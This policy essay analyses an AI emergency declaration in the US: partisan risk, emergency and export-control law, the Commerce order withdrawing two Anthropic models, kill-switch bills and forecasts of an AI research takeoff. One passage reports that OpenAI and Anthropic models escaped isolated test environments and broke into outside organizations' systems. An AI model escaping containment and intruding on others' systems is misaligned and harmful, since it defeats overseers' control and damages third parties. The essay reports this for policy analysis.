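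Climate policy shows that a Republican sponsor may not keep an issue from becoming partisan once the party's leaders decide to oppose it. In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman proposed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. McCain still supported the idea when he ran for president in 2008. But in 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a similar bill backed by President Obama, and the Senate never voted on it. For AI, support from several Republican committee members would be better protection than one famous dissenter, and Trump's acquiescence would be better still.

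A second reply is that people's concern about AI may be too strong for a politician to change. Concern based on losing a job or living near a data center does not depend on Sanders, and voters in Republican areas have restricted data centers without adopting the rest of his politics. This reply is plausible for AI in general but less convincing for superintelligence, which few people have experienced and most must learn about from others.

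General concern could also survive while support for a particular remedy collapses. Suppose Republicans are a third of voters and their support for a pause falls by 20 points, as their support for the Green New Deal did. Republican support would fall from 44% to 24%, but support among all voters in Politico's poll would fall only from 48% to about 41%, still more than the 31% who wanted to continue. Republican senators care far more about the drop among Republicans, and a bill needs some of those senators' votes to overcome a filibuster. Partisan coding would therefore hurt a pause in Congress before the damage was clear in national polls.

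Researchers could measure the risk before anyone drafted another declaration by showing people the same text and randomly attributing it to Sanders, a Republican senator, both or nobody. If Republicans who saw both names supported a shutdown power as much as those who saw no name, a joint declaration would be reasonably safe, at least until party leaders responded.

### What to look for in polls after December 2026

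If AI risk were becoming partisan, Republican support would fall while Democratic support held steady or rose. A wider gap between the parties would not be enough to show this, since the gap on climate grew in 2019 without any fall in Republican support. If support fell in both parties, people would more likely be losing interest in AI or growing used to it.

The Annenberg survey is a useful baseline because it has asked the same question twice. Between February and March and June and July, the share saying there was too little AI regulation rose in both parties, from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. But if about 400 Republicans answer each time, chance alone could easily produce a change of up to seven points. A drop among Republicans from 58% to 55% would therefore mean little, while a drop to 45% with Democrats still near 80% would be a serious sign that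 the issue was becoming partisan.

Opinion can also swing for reasons unrelated to Sanders. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), AI's net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable) rose from -9 points in September to +1 in October. The midterms, the outages and Trump's changing statements all came between the September polls and the December speech, so comparing September with January would include their effects too.

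It would help to compare Republicans who have heard of the declaration with similar Republicans who have not. If support has fallen only among those who have heard of it, the speech or its coverage is a more likely cause, although people who follow political news also hear more from their party's leaders. It would also help to compare support for different policies. If Republican support falls for the pause and the ban but not for a shutdown power with a Republican sponsor, voters are reacting to Sanders's remedies, and AI risk more broadly could still avoid becoming partisan. If support for the shutdown power also falls, AI risk itself is becoming a Democratic cause, and a later declaration would have to overcome that before Republicans would act on it.

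## Whether a declaration can prepare the use of real powers

Even if a later AI emergency declaration persuaded both parties, officials would still need legal authority to make a company do anything. An earlier nonbinding declaration would not supply that authority, though a court might give it some weight as evidence. It is harder to say whether the earlier declaration would make Congress or the president more willing to act, and that depends a good deal on what the president already wants.

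### How a president activates emergency powers

Under the National Emergencies Act, the president starts by declaring a national emergency in a proclamation or order. The Act doesn't define "emergency". The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The declaration gives the president no general emergency power. The president has to name the statutes he or she intends to use, and each has its own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, requires a threat wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so it fits a Chinese company's AI system better than an American one that has escaped control in California. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, and wired networks when war threatens. Closing them might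 cut a dangerous system off from the internet, along with many other users, but the Act doesn't let the president order a company to stop training a model.

An emergency ends if the president terminates it or fails to renew it after a year. Congress can also end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto a joint resolution like a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. This is why the votes against Trump's border emergency in 2019 failed to end it. The 1976 Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Congress replaced that procedure in 1985 because of a Supreme Court decision about a student visa.

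### Why a resolution binds nobody

Immigration authorities suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule them, and the House did so by resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not change Chadha's legal position this way. To change people's legal rights, Congress has to pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president to sign or veto.

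Congress can say that AI is an emergency in a simple resolution, which one chamber adopts, or a concurrent resolution, which both adopt. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019) explains that these statements of opinion have no legal force because they don't go to the president. They can't oblige an AI company to do anything or let an official give it orders. Putting the same words in a bill as a "sense of Congress" provision doesn't change this, because the provision only expresses an opinion even after the bill becomes law.

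The Brennan Center counted 13 powers that become available when Congress declares a national emergency. After *Chadha*, trying to activate them by concurrent resolution would be risky, because a company could argue that only a law can do that.

A resolution is also easier to pass if it doesn't go to the president, and Democrats could adopt one in 2027 without Trump's signature. But the Senate normally takes up such resolutions by unanimous consent. One senator's objection could force the sponsors to use scarce floor time, and they might then need 60 votes to end debate.

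### What a court might do with a nonbinding finding

Lawyers might cite a nonbinding resolution in a later case as evidence of what Congress intended an older law to cover. But courts look for the intent of the Congress that passed the law, so a resolution adopted in 2027 would be weak evidence of what Congress meant by an export statute it passed in 2018.

A declaration could even hurt the government. If it said that AI was an emergency and that the government needed new powers, a company resisting a shutdown order could quote it as an admission that existing powers were insufficient. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reasoned similarly about a bill the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, taking the vote as a sign that the controls had not traditionally covered such use. Sponsors could reduce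 the risk by adding that the declaration takes no position on the limits of existing law.

Findings that Congress enacts as part of a statute carry more weight, but not always in the way Congress intended. The Americans with Disabilities Act began with a finding that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. In 1999 the Supreme Court used that number to interpret the Act narrowly, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to include everyone who wears glasses. Congress had to rewrite the law in 2008. A finding that named a few AI dangers could similarly lead a court to read the statute as excluding others.

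A resolution might help a president acting at the edge of his authority. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that ended Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts, partly because Congress seemed to accept such settlements. The Court noted that Congress had not "even passed a resolution" against the agreement. By the same reasoning, a resolution urging the president to restrain dangerous AI systems might count slightly in the government's favor. But presidents had by then been settling claims against foreign governments for well over a century, and they have no comparable history of shutting down AI models.

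People suing an AI company could also cite a declaration. In a lawsuit over an accident, they usually have to show that the company should have foreseen the danger, and a declaration would suggest that the danger was public knowledge. However, AI companies have published many warnings of their own, which would be better evidence.

When Stacey reviewed the climate declarations in 2022, courts had yet to rule on any of them. She discussed a 2004 case in which Britain's highest court considered the detention of foreign terrorism suspects. The judges treated the existence of an emergency as a political matter that they could not review, but they still found the detentions incompatible with human rights law. A legislature that declares an AI emergency would therefore help the government on a question that judges tend to leave to politicians, but judges would still decide what the government may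 do about the emergency.

### The tariff ruling and improvised powers

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to President Trump's tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then taxed imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reported.

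Six justices agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before letting the executive decide matters of great economic or political importance. "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes," he wrote (quoted in Reason, 2026). But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The other three justices in the majority did not rely on the doctrine. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, argued that the decision might limit presidents well beyond trade, but that the doctrine's future was far from settled.

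Under either line of reasoning, the ruling makes it risky to base AI powers on an old emergency statute. The Cato Institute pointed out that if Trump had won, a later president could have used the same words to restrict trade in fossil fuels, by describing Chinese coal and Russian oil revenues as foreign threats. That president could also have tried to apply them to AI. After the ruling, a president who used the same statute to order American companies to stop training advanced models would probably lose in court unless the government could point to words that clearly cover such an order, and a nonbinding declaration would not provide those words.

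The speed of the courts complicates this. The Supreme Court ruled about a year after Trump imposed the first of the tariffs, and the government kept collecting them in the meantime. The government may have to refund roughly $166 billion, according to *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. In a takeoff lasting four months, an unlawful shutdown order could achieve its purpose before the Supreme Court considered it. But a lower court could suspend the order within days, and the government can't undo what a dangerous system does after a judge lets it back online.

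### Two models shut down without an emergency

The government has already taken advanced AI models off the market without declaring an emergency. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it withdrew both models from everyone. They stayed offline until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

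The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rules under the Act let officials send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a license for a particular kind of export, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

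The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If officials acted on similarly disputed evidence during a takeoff, an earlier declaration that AI in general is an emergency would not help the public decide whom to believe about a particular model.

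The order's legality is also unclear. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply from the model as a release of its technology. The department had said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own system on the answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and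 the government withdrew the order a week later.

An ordinary export law served the government better than an emergency statute would have, even though a declaration with full legal force was already available. The United States has had a national emergency since 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting its information and communications technology. According to Harvard Law Review, that emergency was a poor fit because its purpose was to control imports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

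Export controls would do much less to stop a takeoff. The order shut the models down worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them would have kept serving Americans. The order also still let Anthropic's American employees use both models inside the company, including to build better ones. A takeoff driven by AI systems doing AI research inside a company could therefore continue under an order like this.

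The government also has less formal ways to influence AI companies. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July, OpenAI was free to release the model widely.

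*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argued that companies now effectively need permission to release their best models. Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework and expressly said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

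These episodes suggest that a determined administration can act quickly without an earlier declaration. But improvising can damage the government's credibility. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter came, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. If people believe that officials used a safety warning to punish a company, they have a reason to distrust the next warning, even if nobody in Congress ever misused the word "emergency".

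### What standby powers would add

The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House bill on shutdown orders, would leave courts less to interpret because it lists what the Secretary of Homeland Security may order. It protects both Americans and foreigners. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm its compliance, which the government would verify. The Secretary would report to Congress, and the company would have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Commerce's letter to Anthropic came with few of these safeguards.

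The bill has gaps that matter for a takeoff. The Secretary could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and incidents during structured testing would not count. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in tests. MeriTalk, a trade news site, described how OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment that summer and compromised another company, Hugging Face, and how Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and broke into three organizations' systems. The bill describes a structured test as one in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that a test no longer qualified once it spilled onto the real internet. The company would probably argue the opposite, at a time when a long dispute would hurt both sides.

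The bill also defines the companies it covers by the technology they make available to others. A company that kept its most capable model in-house might argue that the shutdown power does not apply to that model. Congress could close both gaps with a few words, but it would have to do so before anyone needed the power.

Another bill from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has language that could help. It defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control. A shutdown power that used this definition would let officials act before anyone was hurt. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and regulators could raise but not lower that threshold.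 If developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Unlike a standby power, the prohibitions in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply without an incident to trigger them. MeriTalk reported that a company that broke them could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Legislators who backed the Act would therefore have to accept the costs of a pause now, whereas a standby power costs most companies almost nothing until officials use it.

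Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a much broader standby power. They can make emergency regulations when an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", if the need is urgent and existing laws may not be enough. An emergency can include a threat of serious damage to human welfare from disrupted energy supplies or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

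Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers must begin emergency regulations by stating what the emergency is, so the same document declares the emergency and grants the powers. Parliament's 2019 climate emergency motion did not activate these powers. Ministers could probably use the Act to order a British data center to shut down, though not one in California. But they might not use it even in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived, they relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead.

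American state legislatures may also have emergency powers. Thirty-five state constitutions contain a version of a provision that the federal government drafted during the Cold War to let legislatures keep the government running after a disaster. Legislatures have rarely used these provisions, so courts have not settled what they cover, and some versions mention only disasters caused by an enemy attack. A legislature could propose an amendment that clearly covers AI disasters. This would prepare the state better than a resolution would, but it would help officials deal with the damage without stopping the AI system that was causing it.

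The policy group LawAI wants Congress to act before the next major incident by requiring companies to report incidents and giving the government defined powers to respond. Rozenshtein also called on Congress to set standards and a process for controlling advanced models. Neither proposal requires Congress to declare an emergency first.

### Turning a resolution into a power

A short example shows how little of a nonbinding declaration would survive if Congress wanted it to authorize something. Suppose the Senate adopted this text:

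> Resolved, That it is the sense of the Senate that advanced artificial intelligence is a national emergency.

To give an official a power, the sponsors would have to replace the main clause with something like this:

> If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an artificial intelligence system has escaped its developer's control, the Secretary may order the developer to shut it down for up to 30 days.

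The new clause names an official, an event and an action, but it would still be only an opinion if the Senate adopted it as a resolution. For it to become law, the text would have to open with "Be it enacted" instead of "Resolved", the House would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override his veto. Enacting the original sentence instead would still give nobody the power to shut anything down. A workable law would also need definitions, a penalty for disobedience and a way to appeal, which take up most of the Kill Switch Act's 15 pages.

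A legislature that can't yet pass such a law could attach a full draft of it to a nonbinding declaration. The draft would have no legal force, but legislators could argue about the definitions before a crisis. If officials had only eight weeks to respond to a takeoff, starting from an agreed text might save several weeks. The draft would also help show which members supported a specific power and which only supported calling the situation an emergency.

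### When a nonbinding vote prepares a binding one

The United States has at least one good example of political pre-authorization. In June 1948 the Senate adopted a resolution from Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of its foreign relations committee, advising President Truman to pursue defense agreements with other countries. The resolution was nonbinding, but it showed Truman, a Democrat, that the Senate would probably accept a military alliance. The United States signed the treaty creating NATO the following April, and the Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13.

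The Soviet blockade of Berlin began less than two weeks after the resolution and might have produced the alliance anyway. Vandenberg's resolution also had advantages that an AI declaration in 2027 would probably lack. Truman's State Department had helped to write it, so the president already wanted what the Senate was offering. Vandenberg belonged to the other party. And the resolution concerned a specific step, a treaty that the Senate would later vote on.

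A resolution can also influence officials who don't want to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies watch "sense of" provisions because Congress may change the law if they ignore its wishes, and foreign governments study them for shifts in American policy. The threat of a new law is weaker while a president who opposes strict regulation can veto it. Foreign governments might take a resolution more seriously than agencies would, since a bipartisan vote would suggest what the United States could agree to under a later president.

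The record of climate declarations is less encouraging. Canada passed a net-zero emissions law after its 2019 motion, but Stacey found no connection between the two. A British environment bill mentioned the emergency in its statement of purposes, but it was introduced because of Brexit. Toronto's council declared an emergency, but the city later cut the budget for responding to it.

In New Zealand, one opposition member complained that the declaration had "zero practical effect", while another warned that it would let the government decide what cars people drove and how many flights they took. Opponents of an AI declaration might likewise dismiss it as empty and also fight it as the first step toward a ban. It would then face some of the resistance that a binding law would, without creating any of the powers. A declaration that named a narrow shutdown power and had a Republican sponsor would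 give opponents fewer grounds for attack.

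## Forecasts of AI progress and the time left for a second declaration

An agreed draft law could save several weeks in an emergency. The value of those weeks depends on how soon an AI takeoff starts and how long it lasts. These are separate questions, since a takeoff that starts soon could still be slow. If a takeoff starts soon, Congress has little time to prepare, but the public also has little time to decide that the first declaration was a false alarm. If a takeoff is fast, a government can't write a law or win back trust after it starts.

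### What the latest measurements cover

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by their 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that pace, a tenfold rise each year, continued until late 2027, the best public models could do tasks that take an expert nearly seven working weeks. At the same pace, time horizons would have grown by almost 80% in the three months that the Sanders bill had spent in committee by early December.

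Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which research to pursue is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program.

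The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

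OpenAI has measured how well its agents do its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

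A 27-hour time horizon is hard to reconcile with agents that fail more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and this gap is a good reason not to read the horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in a company. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast by either measure, and OpenAI's figures would understate progress if researchers are handing over harder tasks as the agents improve.

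### From faster research to a takeoff

Neither set of figures shows whether advances in AI will speed up further advances. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

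Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why with a simple model. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimated that they have to work ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

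The model also shows how a takeoff might stall, since a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treated the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Progress could also slow because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, which even a company with unlimited AI researchers can't perform often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that this effect was probably small, but that companies would have to publish more data to settle the question.

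Estimates of how long a takeoff would last are therefore mostly informed guesses. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated about a 60% chance that automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

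By November the group thought the start was closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI researcher that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now inferred from METR's findings. They deserve credit for publishing the miss, which shows that such forecasts can change substantially in the time a bill waits for a hearing.

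Changing a single assumption can move these forecasts just as far. In *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the group's model and varied how quickly AI learns to judge whether an improvement in test scores will be valuable in practice. In the model, AI surpassed top experts in June 2027 with fast learning and in February 2029 with slow learning. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 but thought it could happen as early as 2027. A legislature can't plan around one of these dates, but it could reasonably prepare both for a takeoff that starts within a year or two and for one that starts much later.

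### Six days or three years

Legislatures can pass laws very quickly after a shock. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The US Treasury asked Congress for power to rescue the banks on 20 September 2008. The House rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices plunged, and a revised version became law on 3 October.

Passing a law on emergency powers can take years when Congress is under no pressure to act. A Senate committee began studying the president's emergency powers in 1973, and President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act in September 1976. That law limited existing powers, so Congress did not have to define a new kind of danger.

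The two fast laws are a biased sample, because emergency bills that failed to pass in time are easily forgotten. The six days are also misleading. British officials had drafted much of the Coronavirus Bill years earlier, after a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. Even with that draft, the bill took eight weeks to become law after the WHO declared an international emergency. In the earlier example of a four-month takeoff, officials had only eight weeks left to act, so Congress would have to pass the law and the government would have to use it within that time.

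Within hours of voting down the bank rescue, members of Congress saw the consequences on television. A takeoff inside an AI company might not produce such visible effects. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) described a takeoff driven by better algorithms alone as harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories, and pointed out that AI companies hold the data needed to assess it.

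### When a higher chance of ready powers is worth some lost trust

Suppose a government can stop a dangerous takeoff only if it has suitable powers ready (with probability *q*) and people heed its declaration in time (with probability *r*). If the two are independent, the chance of success is *q* times *r*, which is 12% when *q* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.60. These and the other numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability.

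If an early symbolic declaration raises *q* to 0.25, it helps only while *r*, the chance that people heed the later declaration, stays above 0.48, because 0.25 times 0.48 is also 12%. *r* can therefore fall by up to 12 percentage points. If the early declaration raises *q* only to 0.21, *r* has to stay above 0.57, so it can fall by only about three points. Climate declarations have rarely led to new laws that anyone can trace to them, so the smaller gain in *q* is at least as plausible as the larger one.

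How likely the powers were to begin with also matters. Raising *q* from 0.60 to 0.65 is worth a loss of less than five points in *r*, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 is worth letting *r* fall by half. A symbolic declaration is therefore easiest to justify when Congress is unlikely to act without it, provided the declaration makes Congress more likely to act.

The two chances may not be independent. If Congress has enacted a shutdown power, it and the officials it has put in charge probably take the danger seriously. So *r* should be the chance that people heed the declaration when the powers exist, because heeding it achieves little when they don't. If that chance is 0.80, success rises from 12% to 16%. The tradeoff is calculated the same way, but the relevant loss of trust is then among people who already have the power to act, and it may be smaller than the loss among the public.

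Both sides can cite the possibility of a fast takeoff, which would leave no time either to create powers or to repair lost credibility. With *q* at 0.20 and *r* at 0.60, raising *q* by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the chance of success, while lowering *r* by one point subtracts only 0.2, which favors preparation. But if a false alarm reduced *r* by the same proportion as it reduced belief in the earlier signalling theory example, *r* would fall from 0.60 to just under 0.48, cancelling out the rise in *q* from 0.20 to 0.25.

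### A takeoff in 2027, after five quiet years or after disasters

The table applies the calculation to three possible futures, on the assumption that *r* falls by 15 points if the first declaration looks like a false alarm. The expected loss is 15 points multiplied by the chance that the declaration looks like one. Each arrow runs from the value without an early declaration to the value with one.

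| When the takeoff comes | Powers ready (*q*) | Chance the first declaration looks false | Heeded in time (*r*) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 10% → 12% | 10% | 50% → 48.5% | 5.0% → 5.8% |
| After five quiet years | 30% → 33% | 60% | 60% → 51% | 18.0% → 16.8% |
| After visible disasters | 50% → 52% | 0% | 80% → 80% | 40.0% → 41.6% |

If a takeoff comes within a year of Sanders's speech, few people will have had time to conclude that he was wrong. The problem would be a low *q*, because even a bill that moved quickly through the new Congress would take months. An early declaration could help put a draft law on the agenda, but it is unlikely to raise *q* much. A rushed government would also have more trouble getting people to heed its later declaration, since officials would still be arguing about what they were seeing.

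Five quiet years would give Congress far more time, and a new president would take office in 2029, so *q* starts higher. But by then many people would regard the first declaration as a false alarm, especially if AI had kept improving without the harm it warned of. In the table, this outweighs the gain from preparation. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, since the declaration would help on balance if it raised *q* to 36% instead of 33%. People might also forget one senator's speech, which would limit both the damage and the benefit.

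Much depends on what the declaration led to while it still had the public's attention. A shutdown law enacted in 2027 would still be in force in 2031, even if most voters had come to think the alarm was exaggerated, while a promise to study the problem would probably have been dropped by then. Critics could reply that Congress might repeal or neglect an unpopular law, and that a law written for the models of 2027 might not cover those of 2031.

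Visible disasters would persuade people more than a declaration would. They would raise *q* because legislators would face pressure to act, and *r* because people would have seen what AI can do. The first declaration would look prescient instead of false, but it would add little to what people already knew unless its sponsors had attached a draft law. The disasters could also lead Congress to focus on the wrong problem. After a wave of AI-assisted attacks on banks, it might regulate what customers can do with AI but not the systems that companies use only for their own research, where a takeoff would be more likely to start.

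If the three futures were equally likely, the early declaration would raise the average chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. Assuming the other two futures were equally likely, it would do harm on balance only if the quiet case were at least slightly more likely than both combined. People who accept the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 therefore have less reason to worry about false alarms than people who expect a takeoff in the 2030s. Some critics cite a fast takeoff as the reason to save the word "emergency", but their argument is strongest if that takeoff is still some years away.

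### Who has to heed the second declaration

A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act would depend on the Secretary of Homeland Security, the company's executives and engineers, and any judge the company asked to intervene, not on the public. They could see evidence that the public could not, so an unconvincing speech years earlier would probably matter little to them. Penalties could matter more. At the bill's maximum of $20 million a day, defying an order for eight weeks would cost a company about $1.1 billion, which it might be willing to pay if it believed superintelligence was close.

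Many people at AI companies already want slower progress. In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said that the world lacked these tools and that intense competition pressured each company and country not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A second declaration would not need to convince these people of the danger, but they would still need a rule that also binds their competitors, and whether they get one depends on *q*.

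Public support matters more if the response has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and, because the American lead is much shorter than that, probably an agreement with China. A government might shut down one model for 30 days with little public support, but it could not hold back a valuable industry through several elections if most voters thought it had raised a false alarm. Chinese negotiators would also have little reason to make concessions for a pause they expected the next president to abandon.
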